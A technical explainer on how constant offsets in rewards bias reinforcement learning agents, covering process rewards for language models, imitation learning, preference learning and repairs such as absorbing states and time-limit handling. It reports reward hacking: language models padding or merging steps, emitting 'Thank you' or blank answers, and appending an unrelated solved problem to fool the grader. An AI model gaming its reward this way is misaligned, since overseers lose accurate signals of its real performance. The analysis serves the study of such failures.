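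The models had learned to think about the problem without solving it. One of the paper's examples has three steps of general thinking followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The whole answer scores 2.54, but the solution steps contribute −0.17, so the model would have received 2.71 if it had stopped after the thinking. This happens because thinking steps earn much more than solution steps, not because of an added constant.

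Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the lowest step score, using an approximation that fits into ordinary training code. An extra step can never raise the lowest score, so the model no longer gains by adding easy steps. With this rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and the average test score of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 39.5 to 49.3.

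Using the minimum still gives the model a reason to omit steps, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances to receive a low score. After about 270 updates, a model trained only on the process scores began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which processes text from left to right and so gives a harmless opening a high score even when no solution follows. They prevented the failure by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average test score to 53.3.

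#### A baseline that charges for every step

In a different version of the method, a per-step constant led the models to put the entire solution into a single step. Training methods usually subtract a baseline, such as the average result of other attempts at the same problem, to reduce noise. Subtracting the same baseline once from each attempt's return doesn't change how the attempts compare. Cheng and colleagues instead tried subtracting the average score per step from every step.

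If that average is b, an answer with n steps loses nb. Suppose b is 0.1 and two answers each total 0.6 before the subtraction. An answer with one step keeps 0.5, while an answer with six steps keeps 0. The baseline differs between problems, but within one problem it works like a constant offset of −b per step. A negative b would favour more steps. Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline calculated from the maximum length of an answer, which doesn't depend on how many steps the model writes.

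#### Splitting one step into many

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed both more and fewer steps in the same project. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a process reward model that explains its judgement of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. In one version, the reward was

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict),

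where the verdict is 1 or 0. The model gradually wrote more and more steps. After 80 updates it solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 updates it needed 39, because it had split simple additions into several steps each.

Adding a constant can't cause this. If we add c to the score of every step, the average rises by c whether there are 19 steps or 39. The model gains from extra correct steps because they make each wrong step a smaller share of the total. With one wrong step out of 19, 94.7% of the steps are correct. With one out of 39, 97.4% are correct, which raises the reward by about 0.011.

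The training method can make even such a small gain matter. It compares 16 solutions to the same problem by subtracting their average reward from each solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all 16 have the same verdict, their rewards differ only because their shares of correct steps differ, and the division magnifies those differences to the usual size. This reward scheme led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

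Another scheme used the process scores as a filter. In solutions that did better than average, the model learned only from steps judged correct, and in worse solutions only from steps judged wrong. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions again became much longer. The process reward model missed errors in long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the filter had little effect. These missed errors caused the problem, and again a constant did not.

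#### Packing everything into one step

A scheme from earlier work, which scores each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, had the opposite effect. Without a penalty to prevent it, the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1, while each step of a longer solution earns only a fraction.

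The division can't be the whole explanation, because a solution with nine correct steps earns nine times 1/9, or 1, the same as a solution with one correct step. The scheme also subtracts the average score of all steps in all solutions to the problem from each step's score. For each step, it then adds up the results from that step to the end of the solution. Suppose there are only two solutions, one with a single correct step and one with nine. Their ten scores add up to 2, so the average is 0.2. After the subtraction, the short solution totals 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the long one totals 1 − 9 × 0.2 = −0.8. Dividing both by the standard deviation doesn't change their order.

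Subtracting the average therefore takes 0.2 off the reward for every step, much like the baseline that Cheng and colleagues abandoned. The process reward model also contributed. It still split the single step into parts and usually marked the first part as correct, so the model being trained could reliably get a good score.

### One reward at the end of the answer

Most reinforcement learning for language models doesn't use per-step rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, and that γ is commonly 1. Adding b to that final reward raises the return of every answer by b, long or short, so it doesn't affect the model's preferences.

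The method that compares 16 solutions removes the constant before the model learns from it. Adding b to every final reward also raises the group's average by b, so subtracting the average cancels it. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number has no effect either, because the method divides by the standard deviation, which scales by the same factor. A constant c added at every step does not cancel when the solutions differ in length, because a solution with n steps keeps an extra c × (n − average number of steps) after the subtraction.

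In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, a model trained with a reward based only on the final verdict averaged 41.1% accuracy on three tests. This reward gave the model no direct incentive to change its number of steps, but the model could still exploit it in other ways. Before the researchers added checks on answer format, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The process reward model gave full marks based on the appended solution, while accuracy on the real problems dropped to almost zero.

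The constant must also raise every answer's reward equally. The final reward in *ScalePRM* is the verdict multiplied by a format check, which is 1 for a well-formed answer and 0 otherwise. If a designer adds 1 to the verdict before this multiplication, a wrong but well-formed answer gets 1 while a badly formed one still gets 0, though both originally got 0. Adding 1 after the multiplication avoids this problem.

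A designer who wants an agent to work efficiently may penalize each step, such as each search or other tool call. Suppose an agent gets 1 for solving a task and loses 0.02 for each tool call. On a hard task, 20 calls give it a 30% chance of success, so trying has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, compared with 0 for giving up immediately. On an easier task, the same 20 calls give it a 90% chance of success and an expected reward of 0.5. The agent does best by giving up on the hard task and attempting the easier one. Adding 0.2 to every final reward, including the reward for giving up, would not change that, but lowering the penalty below 0.015 per call would make the hard task worth attempting.

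## Learned rewards whose zero point the data leave open

Sometimes a program infers the reward function from demonstrations of a task, or from people's judgements about which behaviour is better. The zero point of the inferred reward may come from the inference method rather than from the person whose goals the reward should capture. If it does, and the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, the agent's behaviour depends on a constant that nobody chose.

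### Rewards for looking like an expert

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, in 2016. It trains the learner's policy network against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a state and action came from an expert's demonstrations and not from the learner. We write this probability D(s, a), which is unrelated to the duration D. The more a step looks like the expert's, the higher the learner's reward. If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every step.

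Researchers mostly use three formulas to turn the output into a reward. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Discriminator's output | Positive reward: −log(1 − D(s, a)) | Negative reward: log D(s, a) | Either-sign reward: log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Three learned rewards, one always positive, one always negative, and one that can take either sign, rank single steps in the same order. All three are zero after an episode ends, so the positive reward creates a survival bias and the negative reward creates a termination bias. The either-sign reward is the sum of the other two and comes from AIRL, a 2017 method.

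Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use a task with three states to show how the positive reward can go wrong. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For each step, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's frequency divided by the sum of both agents' frequencies. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's steps, so the output is 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so the output is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so the output and the reward for that step are both 0.

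With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10, or about 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the backward move the lowest possible reward, but the learner still gains by making it because it can collect the reward for moving forward again. The direct route beats this detour only if γ is below about 0.73. With either of the other two formulas, the backward move has a huge negative reward, so the direct route is better.

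### Learning to hop without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the positive reward without any learning from the expert. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the learner received 0.69 at every step. In Hopper, where the episode ends when a one-legged robot falls, the learner scored about 1,000 on the task's own reward. This was roughly a third of the expert's score, but it beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's survival bonus is 1 per step, so a robot could score about 1,000 just by standing for a full 1,000-step episode. A fairly good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method with a positive reward has learned anything from its demonstrations.

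The same formula failed on two tasks that a simulated robot arm had to finish in as few steps as possible: reaching a chosen block and pushing one block next to another. People demonstrated both tasks in virtual reality. With the positive reward, the learner failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With Kostrikov and colleagues' full method, which also learns a reward for the absorbing state, the learner quickly learned to imitate the people.

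### Tasks with a wrong way to finish

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, study tasks that can end in failure as well as success. They first analyse an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, finishing earns R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and an expert action earns 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). This is more than R if γ is above 0.618 and about 50R at γ = 0.99. If wrong actions earn −R instead of 0, the loop's return is −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better.

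They then ran experiments on five small grid worlds. They collected 1,000 episodes from a trained expert, each about 10 steps long, and trained three imitators with each reward. In Empty and DoorKey, the agent can end the episode early only by reaching the goal. The other three tasks also have a wrong ending:

- GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as success.
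- RedBlueDoors ends when the agent opens the blue door, but the agent succeeds only if it opened the red door first.
- DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, output fixed at 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |
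| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Either sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

With the positive reward, the agents stayed in the grid until time ran out. With a fixed penalty of 0.69 per step, agents solved Empty without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, agents with the same penalty learned to open the nearest door, which should be red about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give a success rate of 25% in their text but 38% in their table. In RedBlueDoors, the penalty never worked, because going straight to the blue door ends the episode sooner.

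The either-sign reward did best, but its lead over the trained negative reward is small. Each percentage comes from 60 episodes, so the gaps on the last three tasks amount to two, five and seven episodes. The positive reward failed much more clearly. Jena and colleagues also built their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method, and it succeeded in only 26% of GoToDoor episodes. Jena and colleagues say this is because it used the same learned reward after every ending, right or wrong.

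### When the either-sign reward fails

The either-sign reward is zero when the discriminator's output is 0.5, so its typical sign depends on how well the discriminator distinguishes the learner from the expert. Early in training, the learner behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator can easily tell them apart. If the output is 0.1, the learner receives a reward of −2.2 at each step, which creates a termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners with this reward often end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Jena and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because they assume that the learner can already earn positive rewards by copying the expert.

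*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. The table shows results for the three standard formulas with the learning algorithm PPO and five expert trajectories. A score of about 1 matches the expert's performance.

| Task | Can a fall end the episode? | Positive | Negative | Either sign |
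|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode has the same length, and all three formulas did about equally well. In the other four tasks, only the positive reward worked reliably. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. On BipedalWalker, the either-sign reward did very well when Wang and Li replaced PPO with TD3, while the negative reward failed with both algorithms.

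Wang and Li's tasks can't support their suggestion that survival bias may be less common than researchers had thought. In four of the tasks a longer episode is usually better, and in the other two the length is fixed, so the positive reward would not have encouraged the learner to put off finishing any of them.

Wang and Li's results with other formulas show that a positive constant can also be too large. The discriminator's output, which lies between 0 and 1, worked well as a reward on all six tasks. The exponential of the output lies between 1 and 2.72, so even a step that looks nothing like the expert's earns at least 1. With this reward, the learner scored about 0 on Ant, 0.24 on Walker2d and 0.56 on Hopper. Wang and Li suspect that the guaranteed reward harms learning early in training.

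Later work has found the same problem in other methods. *LS-IQ* (2023) points out that IQ-Learn, which learns values from demonstrations without a separate discriminator, can also introduce survival or termination bias because of how it treats absorbing states. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) describes the problem in simulated traffic, where crashing or leaving the road ends the episode. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so the simulated drivers have less reason to avoid crashing.

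To keep the incentive to survive from depending on the discriminator's accuracy, the paper adds an offset that adapts to the discriminator. It presents the offset as leaving the optimal policy unchanged, which is true if the optimal policy under the original reward already stays on the road for the whole episode, because a positive constant adds more to the return of a longer episode. If crashing early was optimal under the original reward, the offset can change the optimal policy, which is presumably what the designer wants.

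### Comparing clips of equal length

Someone who can't demonstrate a backflip can still judge which of two attempts looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train agents from such judgements. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A network learns per-step rewards that predict these choices, while the agent learns to maximise those rewards.

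The predictions use the Bradley–Terry model. If the rewards in the two clips add up to G₁ and G₂, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(G₁)/(exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))).

Only the difference between the totals matters. With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the probability is about 73%. If the clips have n₁ and n₂ steps and we add c to every reward, the difference becomes

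G₁ − G₂ + c(n₁ − n₂).

The last term is zero when the clips have equal length, as in the Atari experiments, where each clip had 25 steps. Adding 10 to every reward would change totals of 3 and 2 to 253 and 252, and the probability would still be 73%. Every value of c fits the choices equally well, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help determine c. The trained network will have some particular c, but that value may depend on accidents such as its starting weights.

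In an episodic task, where the zero point happens to fall can determine what the agent does. In the task with four options, the agent should take exit B. If the learned rewards are all 1 too low, it takes exit A, and if they are all 0.1 too high, it wanders until the limit. Both sets of rewards rank every pair of equally long clips the same way the correct rewards do.

Clips of different lengths do contain information about c. Suppose the clip with a total of 3 has 25 steps and the clip with a total of 2 has 20. Adding 0.1 to every reward raises the probability of choosing the longer clip from 73% to 82%, and subtracting 0.2 lowers it to 50%. But this helps only if people judge clips by their totals. A person who instead judges how good the behaviour looks on average is indifferent between 25 steps and 20 steps of equally good behaviour. The model can reproduce that indifference only by giving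 those steps an average reward of zero, whether the behaviour is good or bad.

### Taking away the early endings

Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero, noting that the rewards' position is "underdetermined by our learning problem". In a task that can end early, the agent would then gain by prolonging stretches of better-than-average behaviour and cutting short any that were worse than average.

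Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though for another reason. The rule that ends an episode often contains information about the task. If an episode stops when a robot falls, an agent may learn to stay upright without any help from human feedback. They wanted to test learning from human preferences alone, so in the robot tasks they replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the allowed range of positions, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, they still restarted the game after it ended but didn't tell the agent, so it experienced one continuous task, where adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the agent's preferences.

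Removing the episode endings also allows behaviour they would have cut short. Hopper's original rules end the episode if the robot tilts too far. Without that rule, the robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Because the task continued after a death, people could compare being dead with being alive. Contractors had instructions to treat an Atari clip as average play if the agent was already dead when the clip started, and as definitely bad if the clip showed the agent dying. Since the learned rewards had a mean of zero, the instruction to treat being dead as average would give it a reward of about zero.

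*imitation* (2022), a paper about an open-source library for imitation and reward learning, warns that variable-length episodes have confounded earlier evaluations. The library's documentation gives the examples of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and MountainCar, where it should drive up a hill as quickly as possible. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward. A method biased towards the right sign may therefore look better than an unbiased one, and two implementations of the same method may get different scores only because their biases differ.

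Kostrikov and colleagues' correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the endings still reveal information about the task. The documentation therefore recommends fixed-length episodes. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or Christiano and colleagues' method on variable-length episodes. The user can override the check, which is acceptable for studying the bias itself or for a complex task with a trivial ending, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from individual steps and so can't exploit the endings.

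### What ideal data could reveal

Demonstrations can contain information about c even if a particular method ignores it. Suppose an expert stands beside an exit. Leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives 0, and the expert must then leave at the next step. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. If we add c to every reward, leaving at once is worth 1 + c and waiting is worth c + 0.9(1 + c), so leaving at once is better by 0.1 − 0.9c.

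If the expert always takes the best action and we see it leave, we learn only that c is at most 1/9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited data from an expert that uses all optimal actions, we learn nothing about the reward beyond which actions are optimal.

An expert that makes mistakes can reveal more. Many methods assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. With a standard amount of noise, the expert in our example leaves at once with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(0.1 − 0.9c))). This is 52% if c = 0 and 31% if c = 1, so we can work out c from how often the expert waits.

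Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function except for potential-based shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant c is a form of shaping, so demonstrations can't determine c, but c doesn't change the ranking of policies either. In the exit example, adding c isn't shaping, because the potential of a terminal state has to be zero. Under these assumptions, demonstrations leave c open only when it has no effect on the ranking of policies.

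If people compare pieces of trajectories of any length, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited data determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Comparing a single step with an empty piece fixes the zero point, because the empty piece has a return of zero. If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, the data determine every return up to a shared shift. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when pieces have a minimum or maximum length. If all the pieces have the same length, the data can't determine the constant c, because c(n₁ − n₂) is zero.

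These theorems describe what a perfect method could learn from the data, but a real method may learn less. For example, GAIL with the positive reward can't represent a penalty per step, even if the demonstrations clearly show that the expert is trying to finish quickly.

The theorems also assume that the model of the expert is correct. Suppose c is really 0, but the expert beside the exit leaves immediately 60% of the time out of habit. If we know the other rewards and use the Boltzmann formula, we infer that c is about −0.34. Skalse and Abate prove that a method based on this formula is guaranteed to find the right ranking of policies even if it is wrong about the amount of noise, but not if it is wrong about the expert in any other way.

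As with the slippery grid, a reward function that is right for one environment may be wrong for another. Skalse and Abate show that demonstrations can't guarantee the right optimal policies if the transition probabilities later change in any state, or, in almost every environment, if the discount factor changes. For example, suppose the learned reward contains an unintended shaping term with a potential of 10 at one state and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, entering that state adds 9 and leaving it a step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9, so the two cancel. If someone reuses the reward with γ = 0.5, the subtraction discounts to 5, so each visit adds a net 4. A constant can cause a similar problem if someone learns a reward in a task that never ends and reuses it in a version where the agent can stop.

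### One score for each answer

Reward models for language models often learn from comparisons between two complete answers to the same prompt. The model gives each answer one score, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores to predict which answer is preferred. Adding the same number b to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore changes no prediction, and b can differ between prompts. Two poems might score 5 and 4, while two answers to a tax question score 1 and 0, even though the poems are no better as answers.

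Adding the same b to the score of every possible answer to a prompt is harmless, even if b differs between prompts, as long as the language model receives one score per answer and cannot influence which prompts it gets. The value of every policy then shifts by the same amount, the average of b over all prompts. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, each prompt is a starting state with its own potential.

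The constant matters again if the language model can affect how many scores it receives. Suppose a reply that settles the user's question scores 1 and ends the conversation. The language model could instead ask an unnecessary question first, which scores 0.3, and then give an answer that scores 0.6. The direct reply has the higher total, 1 against 0.9. But if b = 0.2 is added to each score for every prompt, the totals become 1.2 and 1.3, and the language model scores higher by asking the unnecessary question. Scoring each step of an answer separately creates the same problem.

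Even in a conversation with a fixed number of replies, b can matter if it differs between prompts. Each new prompt contains the conversation so far, including the language model's earlier replies, so the model can steer the conversation towards subjects where b is high.

Giving one option a fixed score also repeats the mistake in the ice cream puzzle. Suppose a program skips the reward model and gives 0 whenever the language model declines to answer. If b for the tax question falls by 2, the two answers score −1 and −2, so declining gets the highest score.

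The constant can also distort comparisons of scores across prompts. If developers keep only answers that score above 3 as training examples, they keep both poems and neither tax answer. The filter selects subjects with a high b instead of good answers.

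## How to make a constant harmless, or choose it on purpose

If nobody knows where the zero of a learned reward should be, the designer can change the task so that the zero doesn't matter. A constant is harmless if it adds the same total to every episode, however long the episode lasts. The designer can arrange this in several ways, each with drawbacks. In some tasks, though, only one constant is right, and the designer needs to find it.

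### Keep paying after the end

The most direct way to make the constant harmless is to keep giving the agent a reward of c after the episode ends. The designer replaces the ending with a state that the agent never leaves, where the reward is c at every step. Jenner and colleagues point out that such a loop can turn any task that ends into one that doesn't. Every trajectory then continues forever, so with γ below 1 the constant raises every return by c/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

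A program doesn't have to simulate the endless steps. An agent that learns values moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this target as

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and d is 1 if that state is terminal and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − d sets the value of everything after the end to zero. To make the repair, a programmer replaces that zero with c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target for the last step becomes r + 1 + 0.9 × 10, or r + 10.

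The drawback is that the learning program needs a change that looks like a bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short test that fails whenever the target for an episode's last step differs from its reward.

### One large payment on the last step

The designer can get the same effect by changing only the rewards, adding c on every step except the last and c/(1 − γ) on the last. In an episode of T steps, the first T − 1 steps add c(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) to the return, and the last step adds γᵀ⁻¹c/(1 − γ). The terms with γᵀ⁻¹ cancel, so every episode's return rises by c/(1 − γ).

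The table shows this for the four-option task, with γ = 0.9, c = 1 and each exit's whole reward given on the last step. Reaching the step limit counts as an ending, so an agent that wanders also receives the reward added at the end.

| Option | Original value | With 1 added per step | With 10 on the last step instead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quit | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Exit A | 3.6 | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| Exit B | 3.54 | 8.23 | 13.54 |
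| Wander | 0 | 10.00 | 10 |

With the plain constant, the agent wanders. With the final payment, exit A is narrowly ahead of exit B, as it was originally.

This repair is a case of potential-based shaping. Let the potential be −c/(1 − γ) in every ordinary state and 0 in the terminal state. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) then equals c on an ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) on the last. If the designer mistakenly uses −c/(1 − γ) in the terminal state too, every step gets c, which is the plain constant that made the agent wander.

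Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* why the final potential has to be zero. Shaping adds a total of γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start) to an episode of N steps, and the agent can affect the first term by choosing where and when to finish. In his example, an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. The potential is 0 where the agent chooses, 1,000 at the first ending and 10 at the second. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the worse ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

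Setting the potential of every ending to zero keeps shaping from changing the agent's preferences. Without discounting, all endings can instead share some other potential, since an agent that is sure to finish collects it exactly once. With discounting, a shared potential of 10 and γ = 0.9 would add 8.1 to an episode of 2 steps but only 1.2 to one of 20. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails because the states just before different endings can have different potentials, which can change which ending the agent prefers.

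The final reward becomes impractically large as γ approaches 1. It is 10c at γ = 0.9, 100c at 0.99 and 1,000c at 0.999, and at γ = 1 no finite value works. This agrees with the earlier result that shifting all utilities by b adds b(1 − m) to each reward, which is zero when the multiplier m is 1. Even at γ = 0.99, a robot with a survival bonus of 5 would receive 500 for the step on which it falls. A robot that stays up eventually collects as much, but if an agent's value estimates start at zero, they don't yet reflect this early in training, so they favor falling.

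The extra reward at the end of an episode also has to match the γ used in training. If someone calculates it for γ = 0.9 and then trains the agent with γ = 0.99, a one-step episode gains 10c and a very long one gains almost 100c, so the constant again favours long episodes.

### Make every episode the same length

If every episode lasts H steps, a constant c added to each reward adds cH to every undiscounted return, so this repair works at γ = 1, where the other two fail. An agent that finishes early has to wait in an idle state until step H, and the designer has to keep adding c to the reward during the wait. In the task with four options, each option would then last 100 steps and gain 100c.

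One drawback is that the agent needs to know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a two-state task. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it gets a reward of −1 at every step until time runs out. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but in a ten-step episode, an agent that can't observe how much time is left does best by never jumping.

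A fixed episode length also excludes from the return anything that would happen after the last step. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot Hopper with a limit of 300 steps and included the remaining time in its input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which maximises the distance covered in 300 steps, even though the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

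### Treat a time limit as an interruption

Many time limits aren't part of the task. Designers restart a simulated robot every few hundred steps so that it encounters varied situations, though they want it to walk indefinitely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls distinguishing true endings from such interruptions the most consequential implementation detail in this kind of training.

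Pardo and colleagues fix this by changing the target. If the episode ends because the pole falls or the robot tips over, the target is the last reward alone. If it ends only because of the time limit, the target still includes γV(s′), the estimated value of continuing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice.

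Skipping this step causes a larger error when a constant has been added. Suppose a task never ends, every reward is 0, and we add 1 to each. With γ = 0.99, every state is now worth 100. If the program treats the time limit as an ending, the target on the last step is 1 instead of 100. An agent that can't see the clock gets both kinds of target for the same state and learns a value in between. If one update in 300 falls on the time limit, the estimate v settles at about 75, the solution of v = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300)v. States that the agent often reaches just before the limit get even lower estimates, so it may learn to avoid them even though they are worth as much as any other state. With the original rewards of 0, every estimate would have been correct.

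Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the correction in a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of −1, and episodes started at a random position and lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the time limit as the end of the task always headed for the nearest goal. With the correction, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is right if time is unlimited. In the Hopper task, the same correction let an agent trained on 200-step episodes learn to hop for at least a million steps.

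The method depends on good estimates of the rewards after the limit, so the agent has to visit those later states in other episodes. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting positions. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs episodes past the limit until the missing rewards are too small to matter. If no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps bring the discounted sum of the missing rewards below 1. Adding 9 to every reward raises the largest possible reward to 10, and the same accuracy then takes 688 extra steps.

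Programmers can also make the opposite mistake of including γV(s′) in the target after a true ending, which teaches the agent what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls "fake continuation values". Puranic and colleagues made the same mistake in their proof when they shifted the value of the terminal state.

Some endings are hard to classify. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive fast, explains that if every collision ends the episode, the agent learns only the value of driving up to the first crash. If someone puts the car back on the track, the crash is an interruption, and the agent should count the rewards that come after it.

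Correcting the target removes only the error caused by artificial endings. If the agent can truly end an episode by falling or reaching a goal, adding a constant to the reward still changes the value of doing so.

### Subtracting the average reward

In a continuing task, reward centering removes the effect of a constant without needing to know c. In an episodic task, however, subtracting the average reward introduces a constant offset. Naik and colleagues warn against doing this with the example of a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0. Every policy is then optimal, including one that never reaches the goal.

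In the undiscounted task with four options, centering changes the best option. An agent that has learned to take exit B gets a total reward of 6 in 6 steps, an average of 1 per step. Subtracting 1 from each reward makes the agent switch to exit A, whose average is 4/2 = 2. Centering again, by subtracting 2 from each original reward, leaves exit A best. Centering may still help an agent learn, as it did in *ProRL*, but in this task it changes the goal.

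### When time has a price

The new goal is to maximize reward per step, which is the right goal if episodes repeat and time is limited. An agent with 600 steps can take exit A 300 times for a total reward of 1,200, or exit B 100 times for a total of 600. Exit B is better only if the agent plays a single episode.

*Maximizing the Rate of Return*, a textbook chapter on deciding when to stop, gives the general theory. Over many episodes, total reward divided by total steps approaches J/D, the average return divided by the average length. An agent that tosses a coin between exits A and B averages a return of 5 and a length of 4, so it earns 1.25 per step. Averaging the two exits' rates would give 1.5, which is too high because the agent spends three times as long on exit B as on exit A.

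Let λ be the highest rate that any policy can achieve. Then J/D is at most λ for every policy and equals λ for the best one. Multiplying by D, which is positive, gives

J − λD ≤ 0,

with equality only for a policy that achieves the best rate. The best policy therefore maximises J − λD. This is also its value in a single episode after we subtract λ from every reward, so the right constant is c = −λ. The chapter calls λ the "shadow" cost of time, because each step spent on this episode is a step the agent can't spend on the next.

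In the task with four options, λ is 2. Adding c = −2 to each reward makes an agent that plays a single episode choose exit A, which is also the best choice when episodes repeat. But only the top choice is guaranteed to match. With c = −2, quitting (−2) ranks above exit B (−6), but when episodes repeat, exit B ranks above quitting because it earns 1 per step and quitting earns nothing.

The chapter's method can calculate λ without knowing the best policy in advance. It starts with a guess for λ, finds the best policy when that guess is subtracted from the reward at each step, and uses that policy's rate as the next guess. Starting from 0 in the four-option task, it finds exit B with a rate of 1, then exit A with a rate of 2, then exit A again, where it stops, which is the same sequence that centering followed.

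One of the chapter's applications is a machine that makes 3 items on its first day after an overhaul and fewer on each later day. An overhaul takes a day and costs as much as one item is worth. In the chapter's text, output halves each day, but the calculation fits a daily fall of 10%. With a first guess of 1.5 items per day for average earnings, the best plan is to run the machine for 7 days between overhauls, which earns 1.83 per day. With 1.83 as the next guess, the best plan is 5 days, which earns 1.88. With 1.88 as the guess, 5 days is best again.

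### Why repetition makes a constant harmless

Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, treats training on repeated episodes as one endless process. He proves that the average return per episode equals the average reward per step multiplied by the average episode length, as long as that length is finite for every policy. If we add c to every reward, a policy's rate becomes

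(J + cD)/D = J/D + c.

When episodes repeat, adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's rate by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Adding 0.1 to each reward made an agent with a single episode wander until it reached the limit. If the episodes repeat, the same addition changes the four rates from 0, 2, 1 and 0 to 0.1, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and exit A is still best.

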